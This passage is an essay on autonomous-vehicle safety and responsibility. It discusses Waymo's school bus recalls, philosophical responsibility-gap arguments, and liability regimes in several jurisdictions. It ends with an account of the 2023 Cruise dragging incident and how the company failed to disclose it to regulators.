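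The flaw is small per mile, but if this software did all the driving in the United States, the flaw would kill 6,600 people a year, all in the same way. The fleet would still kill 16,500 fewer people a year than human drivers, so, like Koopman's red-light fleet, it would pass the net safety test without the repair.

Crash rates do not include failures that cause no collision, such as Waymo's illegal passing of school buses. The 12 school bus citations in Waymo's recall report fell within about seven weeks, when NHTSA put the fleet's driving at roughly two million miles a week. That is at least 0.8 violations per million miles, about two-thirds of Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study, which was 1.28 per million miles.

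Counting only crashes can reward the wrong behavior. A car that stops whenever its software has low confidence will rarely hurt anyone directly, so stopping in front of an ambulance looks safe in crash data.

A supporter of the net safety test can reply that the problem lies in the data, not the test. Total expected harm includes the death of a patient whose ambulance was late and the risk to a child whom a car nearly hit. If a delay raises a patient's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, an analyst should count it as a thousandth of a death. This is right in principle, but someone would have to estimate the harm from each kind of failure and subtract the harm that human drivers cause in the same way, and nobody has the figure for human drivers. Until someone collects it, regulators who rely on the total are leaving these harms out.

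### Are unfamiliar failures worse?

Many people seem to find it worse when a machine kills someone in a strange way than when a person does so in an ordinary way. One reason they might give is that nobody can anticipate a strange failure. Pedestrians protect themselves by predicting what drivers will do. A child who sees a car stop for the school bus has good reason to think it will stay stopped, but the faulty Waymo software could make a stopped car drive on. In one case, a student who had done nothing wrong had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

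People can reasonably complain that they cannot anticipate a machine's failures, but the problem is not always that the failures are new. A child cannot anticipate a drunk driver who runs through stop signals either. The complaint also weakens as people learn how the machines behave, even if the machines remain just as dangerous.

People might also say that a careful person would have avoided the accident. Almost any sober adult would understand that an ambulance needs to get past, or that traffic cones mean a lane is closed. Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation," which is where machine learning is at its worst. If a robotaxi kills someone at a construction site, the family can say that the death was easy to avoid, but so can the family of someone killed by a driver who was reading a text message. Both families have grounds for complaint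 because the death was avoidable, regardless of whether the mistake was a familiar one.

However, a strange cause does not leave the victim worse off. A child hit by a self-driving car that was moving aside for a bus has the same injuries as a child hit by an impatient driver. People also fail in ways that machines don't, through drunkenness, exhaustion and inattention, and these failures seem normal only because they are common.

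If a company wanted to introduce human drivers to a city where cars had always driven themselves, residents would learn that some of the drivers would be drunk, some would fall asleep, and many would look at their phones at 60 miles per hour. They would find these failures bizarre and probably inexcusable. If novelty made a failure morally worse, a death caused by a drunk driver would be worse in that city than in ours, which is hard to believe.

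In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, describes robotaxis as replacing one set of transportation problems with another. Waymo responds that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. If the new problems are smaller than the old ones, their novelty is not a good reason to reject robotaxis. A better reason to take a novel failure seriously is that it may reveal a wider defect.

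### What a novel failure is evidence of

Robotaxis in a fleet share the same software, so when one passes a school bus, the same thing has probably happened elsewhere. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025 after a video showed one Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta. Given how far the fleet drives, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred, and this proved correct.

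A novel failure is also evidence about how a company tests its software. The school bus fault came from an update to how the software predicts other road users' behavior. Waymo did not catch this side effect in its checks before release, so it may be missing other faults too. Its monitoring after release worked better, since engineers noticed the rise in violations and found the cause within weeks.

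A failure that recurs after a repair is more worrying than the original failure, because it suggests that engineers misunderstood the problem or fixed only part of it. For example, suppose a regulator is assessing a new company without much of a record. The regulator thinks the company is either careful, in which case one repair in ten fails, or careless, in which case half fail. A careful company's fleet would kill 0.4 people per 100 million miles, and a careless company's 1.5. The regulator starts out 80 percent sure that the company is careful.

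| | Chance that the company is careful | Expected deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 0.62 |
| After one failed repair | 44% | 1.01 |
| After two failed repairs | 14% | 1.35 |

After two failed repairs, the regulator should expect the fleet's death rate to exceed the national rate of 1.20, even though the fleet has not killed anyone. A few harmless incidents can therefore make a fleet fail the net safety test, because that test depends on expected harm. The calculation, which uses invented figures, can also favor the company. If the first repair had succeeded, the regulator would have become 88 percent sure that the company was careful.

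The same incidents should change the estimate much less for a fleet with a long record. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 cover the months when its cars were passing school buses and entering construction zones, so the total already includes any injuries those faults caused. The incidents do not give reason to doubt that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

These failures are a reason to doubt forecasts about situations that the record barely covers. A fault that has been harmless so far may not stay harmless once there are more cars or they drive in new places. The power cut is the clearest example. Stalled robotaxis are mostly a nuisance when a city has a few hundred of them and few people need an ambulance. Koopman argues that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. In an earthquake, the whole city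 could lose power, remote workers might be unable to reach the cars, and fire crews would need every street. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles would provide almost no evidence of how the fleet would behave.

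## Whether anyone can answer for a machine's failure

The fault that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses caused no known collisions, but suppose a similar fault kills a child in the imaginary city. An engineer at a robotaxi company changes how the software predicts what other road users will do, so that the cars hold up buses and fire engines less often. The new version does better than the old one in the company's tests, but none of the tests includes a school bus with its lights flashing. A manager approves the release. Three weeks later, an empty car stops for a school bus, calculates that it is in the way, drives on and kills a girl crossing the road. The regulator licensed the fleet because it kills fewer people than human drivers do, which is still true after the crash.

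When a driverless car causes harm, it is hard to say whom to blame, though nearly everyone would blame the driver if a person had been driving. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

### Control and knowledge

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people can be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different action. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets both conditions. People who burn their house down while using a candle properly are responsible, because they knew what a candle does and could control it. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

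Machines that learn make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a failure. Matthias describes an elevator that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but cannot predict what the elevator will do on a given afternoon. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation. With neural networks, engineers also cannot read what the network has learned and have to infer it from tests. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these errors to deserve blame.

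Robotaxis fit this description less well than the elevator does. Engineers test each version of the software before installing it, so someone decides what goes on the road. But they cannot predict everything a version will do, so the knowledge condition is the harder one to meet.

In the bus crash, everyone has an excuse. The engineer made the change but did not expect it to affect a car that had already stopped for a school bus. The manager controlled the release but knew only that the tests had gone well. One employee may have known that the tests left out school buses, and another that the change affected how the car responded to them, without either knowing both. The regulator could have kept the fleet off the road but knew little about the new version.

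The strength of these excuses depends on how specific a person's foresight has to be. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, raise this problem for criminal law. If foreseeing a general risk of harm is enough, everyone who releases driving software is negligent, because they all know that a large fleet will eventually kill someone, but almost nobody is ever negligent if they must foresee the particular accident. A sensible standard is somewhere in between. The manager could not have foreseen this girl on this street, but she could have foreseen that changing how cars respond to buses might make them behave badly around school buses. She was probably careless, because she should have asked whether anyone had tested that.

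### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers built it to learn and choose for itself, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted some risk by sending it out, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may miss. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

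He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too immature to be responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that there is no gap in responsibility in that case, because the adults who arm the children are responsible for the killings. They add that it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. By the same reasoning, a company that releases incompetent driving software is responsible for the results. The comparison is less helpful once the software has passed every reasonable test, because a learner who passes the driving test becomes responsible for their own driving and software does not.

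Sparrow's conclusion does not apply to ordinary traffic, where people die in crashes that were nobody's fault and few would say that this makes driving wrong. But one of his reasons is still relevant. He argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The girl's parents have at least as good a claim to those answers as the families of enemy soldiers.

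In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher thinks that when nobody deserves punishment, people's wish to punish a wrongdoer is harder to deal with than compensation for victims, which insurance funds or no-fault liability can provide. On his account, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. The manager's oversight in the bus crash probably does not meet that standard. Danaher also thinks large teams dilute blame, because no member has much control over the finished machine.

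He is only partly right about teams, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If five reviewers approve the release without reading the test report, and any one of them who read it would have noticed that it left out school buses, each is fully to blame.

Danaher does not oppose autonomous machines, but he worries that the public will find a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. He also accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping justice. The gap he describes is therefore mainly a reason to expect trouble after a crash, and only a weak reason to keep safer cars off the road.

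### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems. The table applies their categories to the bus crash.

| What is missing | In the bus crash | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse | Give someone the knowledge and authority to stop a bad release |
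| People who can explain their own part | The engineer cannot say why the car drove on | Train staff to understand the system and their role in it |
| Officials who can explain public decisions | The regulator relied on the company's account | Keep enough expertise in the agency to question the company |
| People who see preventing harm as their job | Nobody thought it was their task to ask about school buses | Change training, incentives and the culture of the company |

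This helps explain why more transparent software would not be enough. A readable record might show why the car moved, but the manager would not have had it before the crash.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think senior people can be to blame for a crash that nobody predicted. The manager of a car company, or the head of a road safety agency, can be culpable for what a car does if they allowed it onto the road knowing that its behavior "could not be sufficiently predicted and explained." Nobody can fully predict driving software, so a strict reading of "sufficiently" would blame the manager even for a release that saves 40 lives a year. She is to blame only if it was unreasonable to accept that much uncertainty, which depends partly on what she did to reduce it.

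Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply their approach to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal case focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened and did not. They would extend responsibility to Uber, which was testing technology on public roads before it was ready, and to the state authorities, who allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. When a robotaxi has no operator on board, it is harder to overlook the people who made those larger decisions.

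### Is there a gap at all?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that self-driving cars act in collaboration with the people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do, rather than on their own. This leaves much less room for a gap in responsibility. *Instrumental Robots* explains that on this view the machine pursues a goal under certain rules, while some authority can stop it or take over. In the bus crash, that authority is mainly the company, which can change or withdraw every car in the fleet. The engineer and the regulator have much less power to do so.

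But the company's power over the fleet did not let anyone stop this car in the second before it moved. De Jong (2019) also replies, in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, that many people can be involved without clearly collaborating. In the Austin incident of January 2026, for example, the remote worker who gave the Waymo car a wrong answer about the school bus may never have spoken to the engineers who decided which questions the car would send. Nyholm is right to look for the people behind the machine, but investigators could still blame the worker because that mistake is the easiest to see.

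In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the ethicist Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of such a gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, which accompanies an interview with him, separates responsibility into attribution, accountability and answerability. The engineer in the bus crash may bear some of these and not others. The death does not reflect anything the engineer wanted, so it is hard to attribute it to the engineer as one would attribute a murder to a murderer. The engineer may not deserve a penalty either, but can still answer for the change by explaining the reasons for it.

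Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. The engineer could answer for the change, the manager for approving it without the right test, the company for keeping its teams apart, and the regulator for never asking about school buses. This is convincing if being responsible means having to answer for something, but less so if it means deserving punishment, because perhaps none of the four did anything bad enough. The gap Danaher describes can therefore remain even when many people are answerable.

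### A surgeon with an excellent record

The company would surely point out that its cars save lives. Imagine a surgeon whose patients die half as often as her colleagues' patients. One morning she is in a hurry and gives a patient a drug without reading his chart, which lists an allergy to it, and he dies. Her record was a good reason for the hospital to employ her and for the patient to choose her, but it does not excuse her for not reading the chart.

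Before anyone has investigated, the surgeon's good record suggests that an ordinary complication is more likely than carelessness. It may also be a good reason to let her keep operating. But once the hospital knows that she skipped the chart, her other patients' survival has no bearing on whether she should have read it.

The hospital chose between this surgeon and another, while the surgeon chose whether to read the chart. Likewise, the regulator chose between a fleet of machines that kills 60 people a year and human drivers who kill 100. Suppose six of the 60 die because of a fault that engineers know about and could repair in a week. In deciding whether to repair it, the company should compare its fleet with the repaired fleet, which would kill 54. The 40 lives the fleet already saves do not justify leaving the fault in place, because the repaired fleet would save 46.

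Matthias similarly argues that even if 97 percent of elevators performed within 1 percent of their best, such a statistic would not rule out errors and so would not help answer the question of responsibility.

The company does not always have to stop the cars when it discovers a fault. If it withdrew the whole fleet for a month, about three more people would die, whereas the fault kills one person every two months on average. The company can keep the cars running if it routes them away from school buses until the repair is ready. But if the manager puts off the repair for a year because the fleet's record is good, she is to blame for the resulting deaths.

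The surgeon could have read the chart without becoming a worse surgeon, but engineers cannot always remove a software fault without making the cars more dangerous in other ways. Cars that brake early for anything that might be a pedestrian will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and someone in the car behind may die. If engineers cannot prevent this without causing the cars to hit more pedestrians, the death is a consequence of a good design. The overall record then does help to excuse the death, because it is evidence that the design was right. The school bus fault is different because the company could make its cars wait for school buses and still let fire engines through.

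### When there is only bad luck

Now suppose the company did everything anyone could reasonably ask. It tested the new version around school buses in hundreds of situations and had outsiders check the results. The car still drove on because of a combination of rain and reflected light that nobody had thought of.

Simpson and Müller compare such cases to the collapse of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, someone is responsible. If it collapses after rainfall expected once in 300 years, possibly nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller also require the risk to be distributed fairly, so the number of lives saved is not all that matters. If a machine's risk is distributed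 fairly and its makers took proper care, some deaths will be nobody's fault.

On this view, demanding a culprit for every death is a mistake. Two managers who approve releases after equally careful testing deserve the same judgment, even if only one of the releases kills someone. By the same reasoning, a careless manager whose release happens to kill nobody deserves more blame than she is likely to get.

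Demanding a culprit can also lead to deaths. Danaher warns that too high a standard of responsibility could slow or block the development of safer cars, and in the imaginary city each year of delay means 40 more deaths. He considers a military model, in which executives would answer for their robots as commanders do for their troops, but points to the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed Yamashita for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Punishing an executive for a fault nobody could have found would be similarly unfair. It could also make the cars more dangerous, because engineers who expect punishment have a reason not to write down their doubts.

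These are good reasons not to punish people who took care, but they do not show that single crashes are uninformative. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that limit. Investigators can often learn more from a crash, because they can look for a missing test or a warning that someone ignored.

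Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to the comparison with bridges because there are established standards of reasonable care for bridges but not yet for AI. They worry that if engineers set the standard, they could honestly conclude that they had done enough when the public would disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors.

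A company that calls a death bad luck needs evidence of why the car didn't stop, what its staff knew, and whether a reasonable test would have caught the fault. Without that evidence, the fleet's good record shows only that the death could have been bad luck.

### What a company owes without blame

Even if an independent investigation finds that everyone took proper care, the company still owes the girl's parents something. Similarly, a man who trips on a loose paving stone and knocks a stranger's phone into a river is not to blame, but he should apologize, explain what happened and probably offer to help pay for a new one.

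Simpson and Müller allow for such duties. They regard the company that sells the malaria drug as responsible for the hallucinations, even if it is not to blame for them, because it knowingly sells a product that can cause serious harm. The robotaxi company similarly has duties even if nobody was careless. It owes the parents an explanation because it chose the software and holds the crash data. It should also compensate them because it earns money by imposing a risk that their daughter never accepted. And it has to repair the fault because it now knows about the danger and controls the software.

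Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. A public fund could pay the parents, but the payment would not explain the crash or fix the cars.

An apology is more difficult, because people usually apologize for something they did wrong. The company cannot honestly say it was careless if it was not, but it can acknowledge that its car killed the girl, that she did nothing to deserve it, and that it regrets putting a car on the road that could do this. The German Ethics Commission's airbag comparison supports such an apology, since the Commission treats such a death as a wrong even if the manufacturer is not liable.

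A specific person should be in charge of meeting these duties. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for military robots in advance. A robotaxi company could name an executive in the same way before it launches. The parents would then know whom to question, and the executive would have a strong reason to ask about school buses beforehand. But agreeing in advance to take the blame does not make a person guilty, so punishing the executive for an unforeseeable fault would still be scapegoating.

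The parents may want someone to suffer for their daughter's death, and an explanation and a payment may not satisfy them. A company may also apologize and pay quickly to prevent further inquiry when a manager had ignored a warning. Someone outside the company should therefore investigate before anyone finds that nobody was to blame.

The company also cannot keep calling the same failure bad luck. After the first death, it knows that its cars may stop for a school bus and then drive on, and it can change them. If the company does nothing and another child dies the same way a year later, somebody there meets both of Matthias's conditions.

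## What law and regulators do after a single failure

The parents of the girl killed in the imaginary bus crash can sue the robotaxi company, and a regulator can make the company change its cars, whoever is morally to blame for her death. Neither has to prove that the fleet kills more people than human drivers do. Courts and regulators mostly deal with the particular failure, and the fleet's overall record affects the outcome at only a few points.

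### How the driver behaved

If a human driver had passed the bus and killed the girl, her parents could sue the driver for negligence. They would have to show that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same situation, and that this caused her death. In many US states, breaking a traffic law without an excuse automatically proves the first part, a rule lawyers call negligence per se. Passing a school bus with its lights flashing would normally qualify.

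A good record is not a defense in court. According to Koopman and Widen, a court decides whether a driver was at fault from the facts of the crash, though a good record may earn the driver a lighter penalty.

The law is less clear when nobody is driving. Koopman and Widen imagine a car whose manufacturer encourages the owner to take a nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the sleeping owner. A human driver who did the same would almost certainly have been negligent, but the owner was not driving, and nobody can sue a computer. State laws differ on who counts as the operator. When Marchant and Bazzi reviewed them in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Texas treated the car's owner as the operator for traffic offenses, while Colorado left liability to existing law.

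Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver." A computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable whenever it fell short. The girl's parents could then win by showing that a reasonable driver would have stayed behind the bus, without having to find the fault in the software. The company could still argue that someone else was partly to blame, as human drivers can.

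*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of a reasonable driver, not an average one. A fleet could therefore crash less often than human drivers do and still be negligent in a particular crash. The paper proposes separate rules for cars that share control with a person, which depend on whether the car monitored the driver effectively and whether the driver should have known to step in.

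Widen and Koopman also want to preserve the American division of labor, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. If the law treats driving software purely as equipment, responsibility for how cars behave could shift from the states to the federal government.

The main practical advantage of a negligence claim over a product liability claim is its lower cost. A product case usually needs experts to examine the design, and they may cost more than a victim could recover for a broken wrist. According to Marchant and Bazzi, between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims over car crashes have ended each year since 2000, compared with fewer than 200 product liability claims against vehicle manufacturers. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman describes product liability as "a last resort" for victims, and not the only claim available after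 a car runs a red light.

A human standard can be too lenient, however. Suppose a robotaxi's sensors detect a cyclist on a dark road long before a person could have seen him, but a software fault makes the car ignore him and it hits him. If no reasonable human driver could have stopped in time, the computer driver was not negligent under that standard. The cyclist would need to bring a product liability claim instead.

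### Whether a safer design was available

A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm. For automated cars, the victim would usually claim that the design is defective. Marchant and Bazzi explain that in most US states, the victim has to identify a "reasonable alternative design" that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In some states, the test is instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

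In the bus crash, the alternative is software that keeps the car stopped until the bus turns off its signals. An expert for the parents could say that this would have taken a few lines of code and cost almost nothing per car. Marchant and Bazzi think such arguments are unfair to manufacturers, because engineers have to choose among an almost unlimited number of possible improvements before a release, while an expert looking back at a crash needs to find only one that would have prevented it.

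Their objection is strongest when the proposed change would cause other crashes, for example by making the software brake for plastic bags. A court should then consider all the deaths that each design would cause. The court would be weighing total safety, but it would be comparing the fleet with a repaired version of itself, so the fleet's advantage over human drivers would not help the company.

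In practice, juries may give little weight to evidence that a product is safer overall. General Motors sold pickup trucks with fuel tanks on the sides, which made fires more likely in side collisions. It argued that the trucks were safer in rear collisions and safer overall than competing trucks with tanks at the back. According to Marchant and Bazzi, juries largely ignored this argument and looked only at side collisions. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court later ordered a new trial.

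A vaccine manufacturer cannot defeat an injured patient's claim by pointing to the people the vaccine protected. Courts also refused to let Honda defend its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. Marchant and Bazzi conclude from such cases that courts would probably compare an automated car with other automated cars. If so, the net safety test's comparison with human drivers would matter little in deciding whether the car was defective.

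Good evidence that a company's cars save lives could still affect punitive damages, because it makes the company look less reckless and may make jurors more sympathetic. But people are poor at using rates. In one experiment that Marchant and Bazzi describe, potential jurors considered two chemical companies equally reckless when one had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000.

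Some tort scholars would give the total a much larger role. They would treat driving software as reasonably designed if testing showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional cars and the manufacturer warned buyers of the remaining risk. The machines in the imaginary city would not qualify, because they reduce deaths from 100 to 60, and the standard would require 50 or fewer.

### Who pays in Germany, the EU and the UK

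In Germany, the girl's parents could claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective. The keeper is usually whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense, which for a robotaxi is normally the operating company. Keepers are liable for deaths and injuries that the vehicle's operation causes, unless the cause was an extraordinary outside event. Their liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is limited to 10 million euros when the car was driving itself, twice the limit for ordinary cars. To recover more, victims have to prove fault or a product defect.

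Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can shut the car down remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly and does not count as its driver. The keeper must buy insurance that covers the supervisor too. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. If that happened with a German robotaxi, a victim could collect from the keeper without having to show whether the worker or the software was more to blame.

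These rules are in force and make compensation simple. But the keeper pays regardless of fault, so compensation does not require finding out why the car failed. The act helps a little by requiring the keeper to store driving data and letting people with legal claims request the data they need.

Directive 2024/2853 will make claims against the manufacturer easier throughout the European Union. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to change their national laws. Cars sold before then remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates they control or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company could not escape liability for the bus crash by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

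The directive also makes it easier to prove a software defect. If the parents present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and showing that it prevents more harm than it causes is not a defense.

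A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has excluded this defense. The defense might cover a failure caused by an unforeseen combination of rain and reflected light, but the manufacturer would have to show that the necessary knowledge was unavailable to anyone, not only to its own engineers. In Germany, the keeper would still have to pay.

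The UK separates compensation, prosecution and investigation. Under a 2018 act, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to the regulator for how an authorized car drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Giannini and Kwik had already identified the UK, France and Singapore as pioneers in adapting criminal liability to self-driving cars.

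The 2024 act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Most of the system is not yet operating. The government plans to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027, with small driverless pilots from 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

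### Recalls, permits and investigations

A lawsuit usually begins after someone suffers harm, but a regulator can act on a failure that hurt nobody. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary investigation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis before seeking a recall. Electrek reports that one such analysis covers 3.2 million Tesla vehicles and examines how their driver-assistance software performs in poor visibility.

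A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its cars must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them for free. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars because their software let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes this had caused, and nobody had to show that the cars crashed more often than others.

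A software recall is often an update that reaches the whole fleet within days or weeks, as with Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones. This avoids much of the conflict between the two tests, because the company can correct the fault without sending passengers back to human drivers. Checking whether the repair works is harder. Koopman warned Congress that frequent software updates would overwhelm NHTSA's ability to manage safety through recalls.

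State regulators can take more drastic action against robotaxi companies by taking away the permit they need to operate. Since July 1, 2026, California police have had a way to bring robotaxi traffic violations to the permit authority's attention. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law may issue a notice to the manufacturer.

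The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a power to cite companies for moving violations, but Wheelfront points out that the notices issued under it carry no fine. The company must report the details, and the department investigates. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). That threat is much more serious than a traffic fine, provided the department is willing to use it. The notices also create a record of dangerous behavior that crash statistics miss.

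The new regulations also cover some of the other novel failures. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Both rules might have helped in Austin, where ambulances had to wait behind stalled robotaxis.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States, however good the airline's safety record. It investigates only selected road crashes, although flying is far safer than driving. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Engineers therefore have less reason to hide their doubts.

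Investigating every serious robotaxi crash in the same way would be feasible at present. Waymo counted only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in its first 271 million driverless miles. If automated cars took over most driving, there would be many more such crashes, and investigators might have to limit themselves to those that suggested a new or recurring fault.

Aviation's practice of grounding aircraft is harder to apply to robotaxis. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the US aviation regulator grounded about 170 similar planes until airlines had inspected them. Most passengers could take other planes, which were about as safe. Suspending a robotaxi fleet sends many of its passengers back to human drivers, which in the imaginary city would cause about three more deaths a month. A regulator therefore needs a stronger reason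 to suspend a fleet than to investigate it.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. Cruise says the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

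Cruise called its car's collision with the woman unavoidable, and the driver who fled was mainly to blame for it. But the car then dragged her, which was a separate failure. An engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise met regulators the next day. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were to brief state and federal safety officials. Those colleagues learned about it while watching the video with the officials. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise intended to play the whole video at each meeting, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging,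 because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself."

The California DMV gave a different account. In Luu's summary, the department claimed that the video Cruise played ended before the dragging and that the company did not disclose the car's second movement. The department learned of that movement from another government agency. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video and did not correct its public account after its officials had seen the full video. It was eager to establish that a human driver had caused the original collision.

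On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise and its owner, GM, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. But it found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. A judge directed Cruise to submit the firm's report with its proposed settlement, as Cruise (2024) noted in a filing with the state utilities commission. Although the report may be limited because the companies involved paid for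 it, it gave the public a far more detailed explanation than Cruise had offered after the crash.

The fines were small. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered California $75,000 when it could have been fined $1.5 million, and the utilities commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for leaving the dragging out of reports under the federal crash reporting order. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

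In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to commercial service.

Cruise probably lost its permits more because of the concealment than because of the crash. The department let the fleet keep operating for three weeks after the collision, and all three fines were for what Cruise reported or failed to report. If Cruise had described the dragging at once and proposed a repair, it might have faced a recall and a temporary restriction instead. Waymo has kept its permits through several recalls, although none of the failures that led to them hurt anyone as badly.

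The failure itself also mattered, because the department justified the suspension partly by finding that the cars were not safe for public operation. Koopman (2024) notes that even before October, the department had asked Cruise to halve its active fleet after a crash with a fire truck. The concealment made the safety problem worse, because the department could not assess a failure it did not know about and had no reason to trust Cruise to report the next one.

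GM's decision to end the service was ultimately a business one. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small fraction of what GM had spent on Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise much more because it stopped the company's income and gave Waymo time to get ahead. A richer or more patient owner might have continued, so the case does not show that one crash is enough to end a robotaxi company.

### The verdict against Tesla

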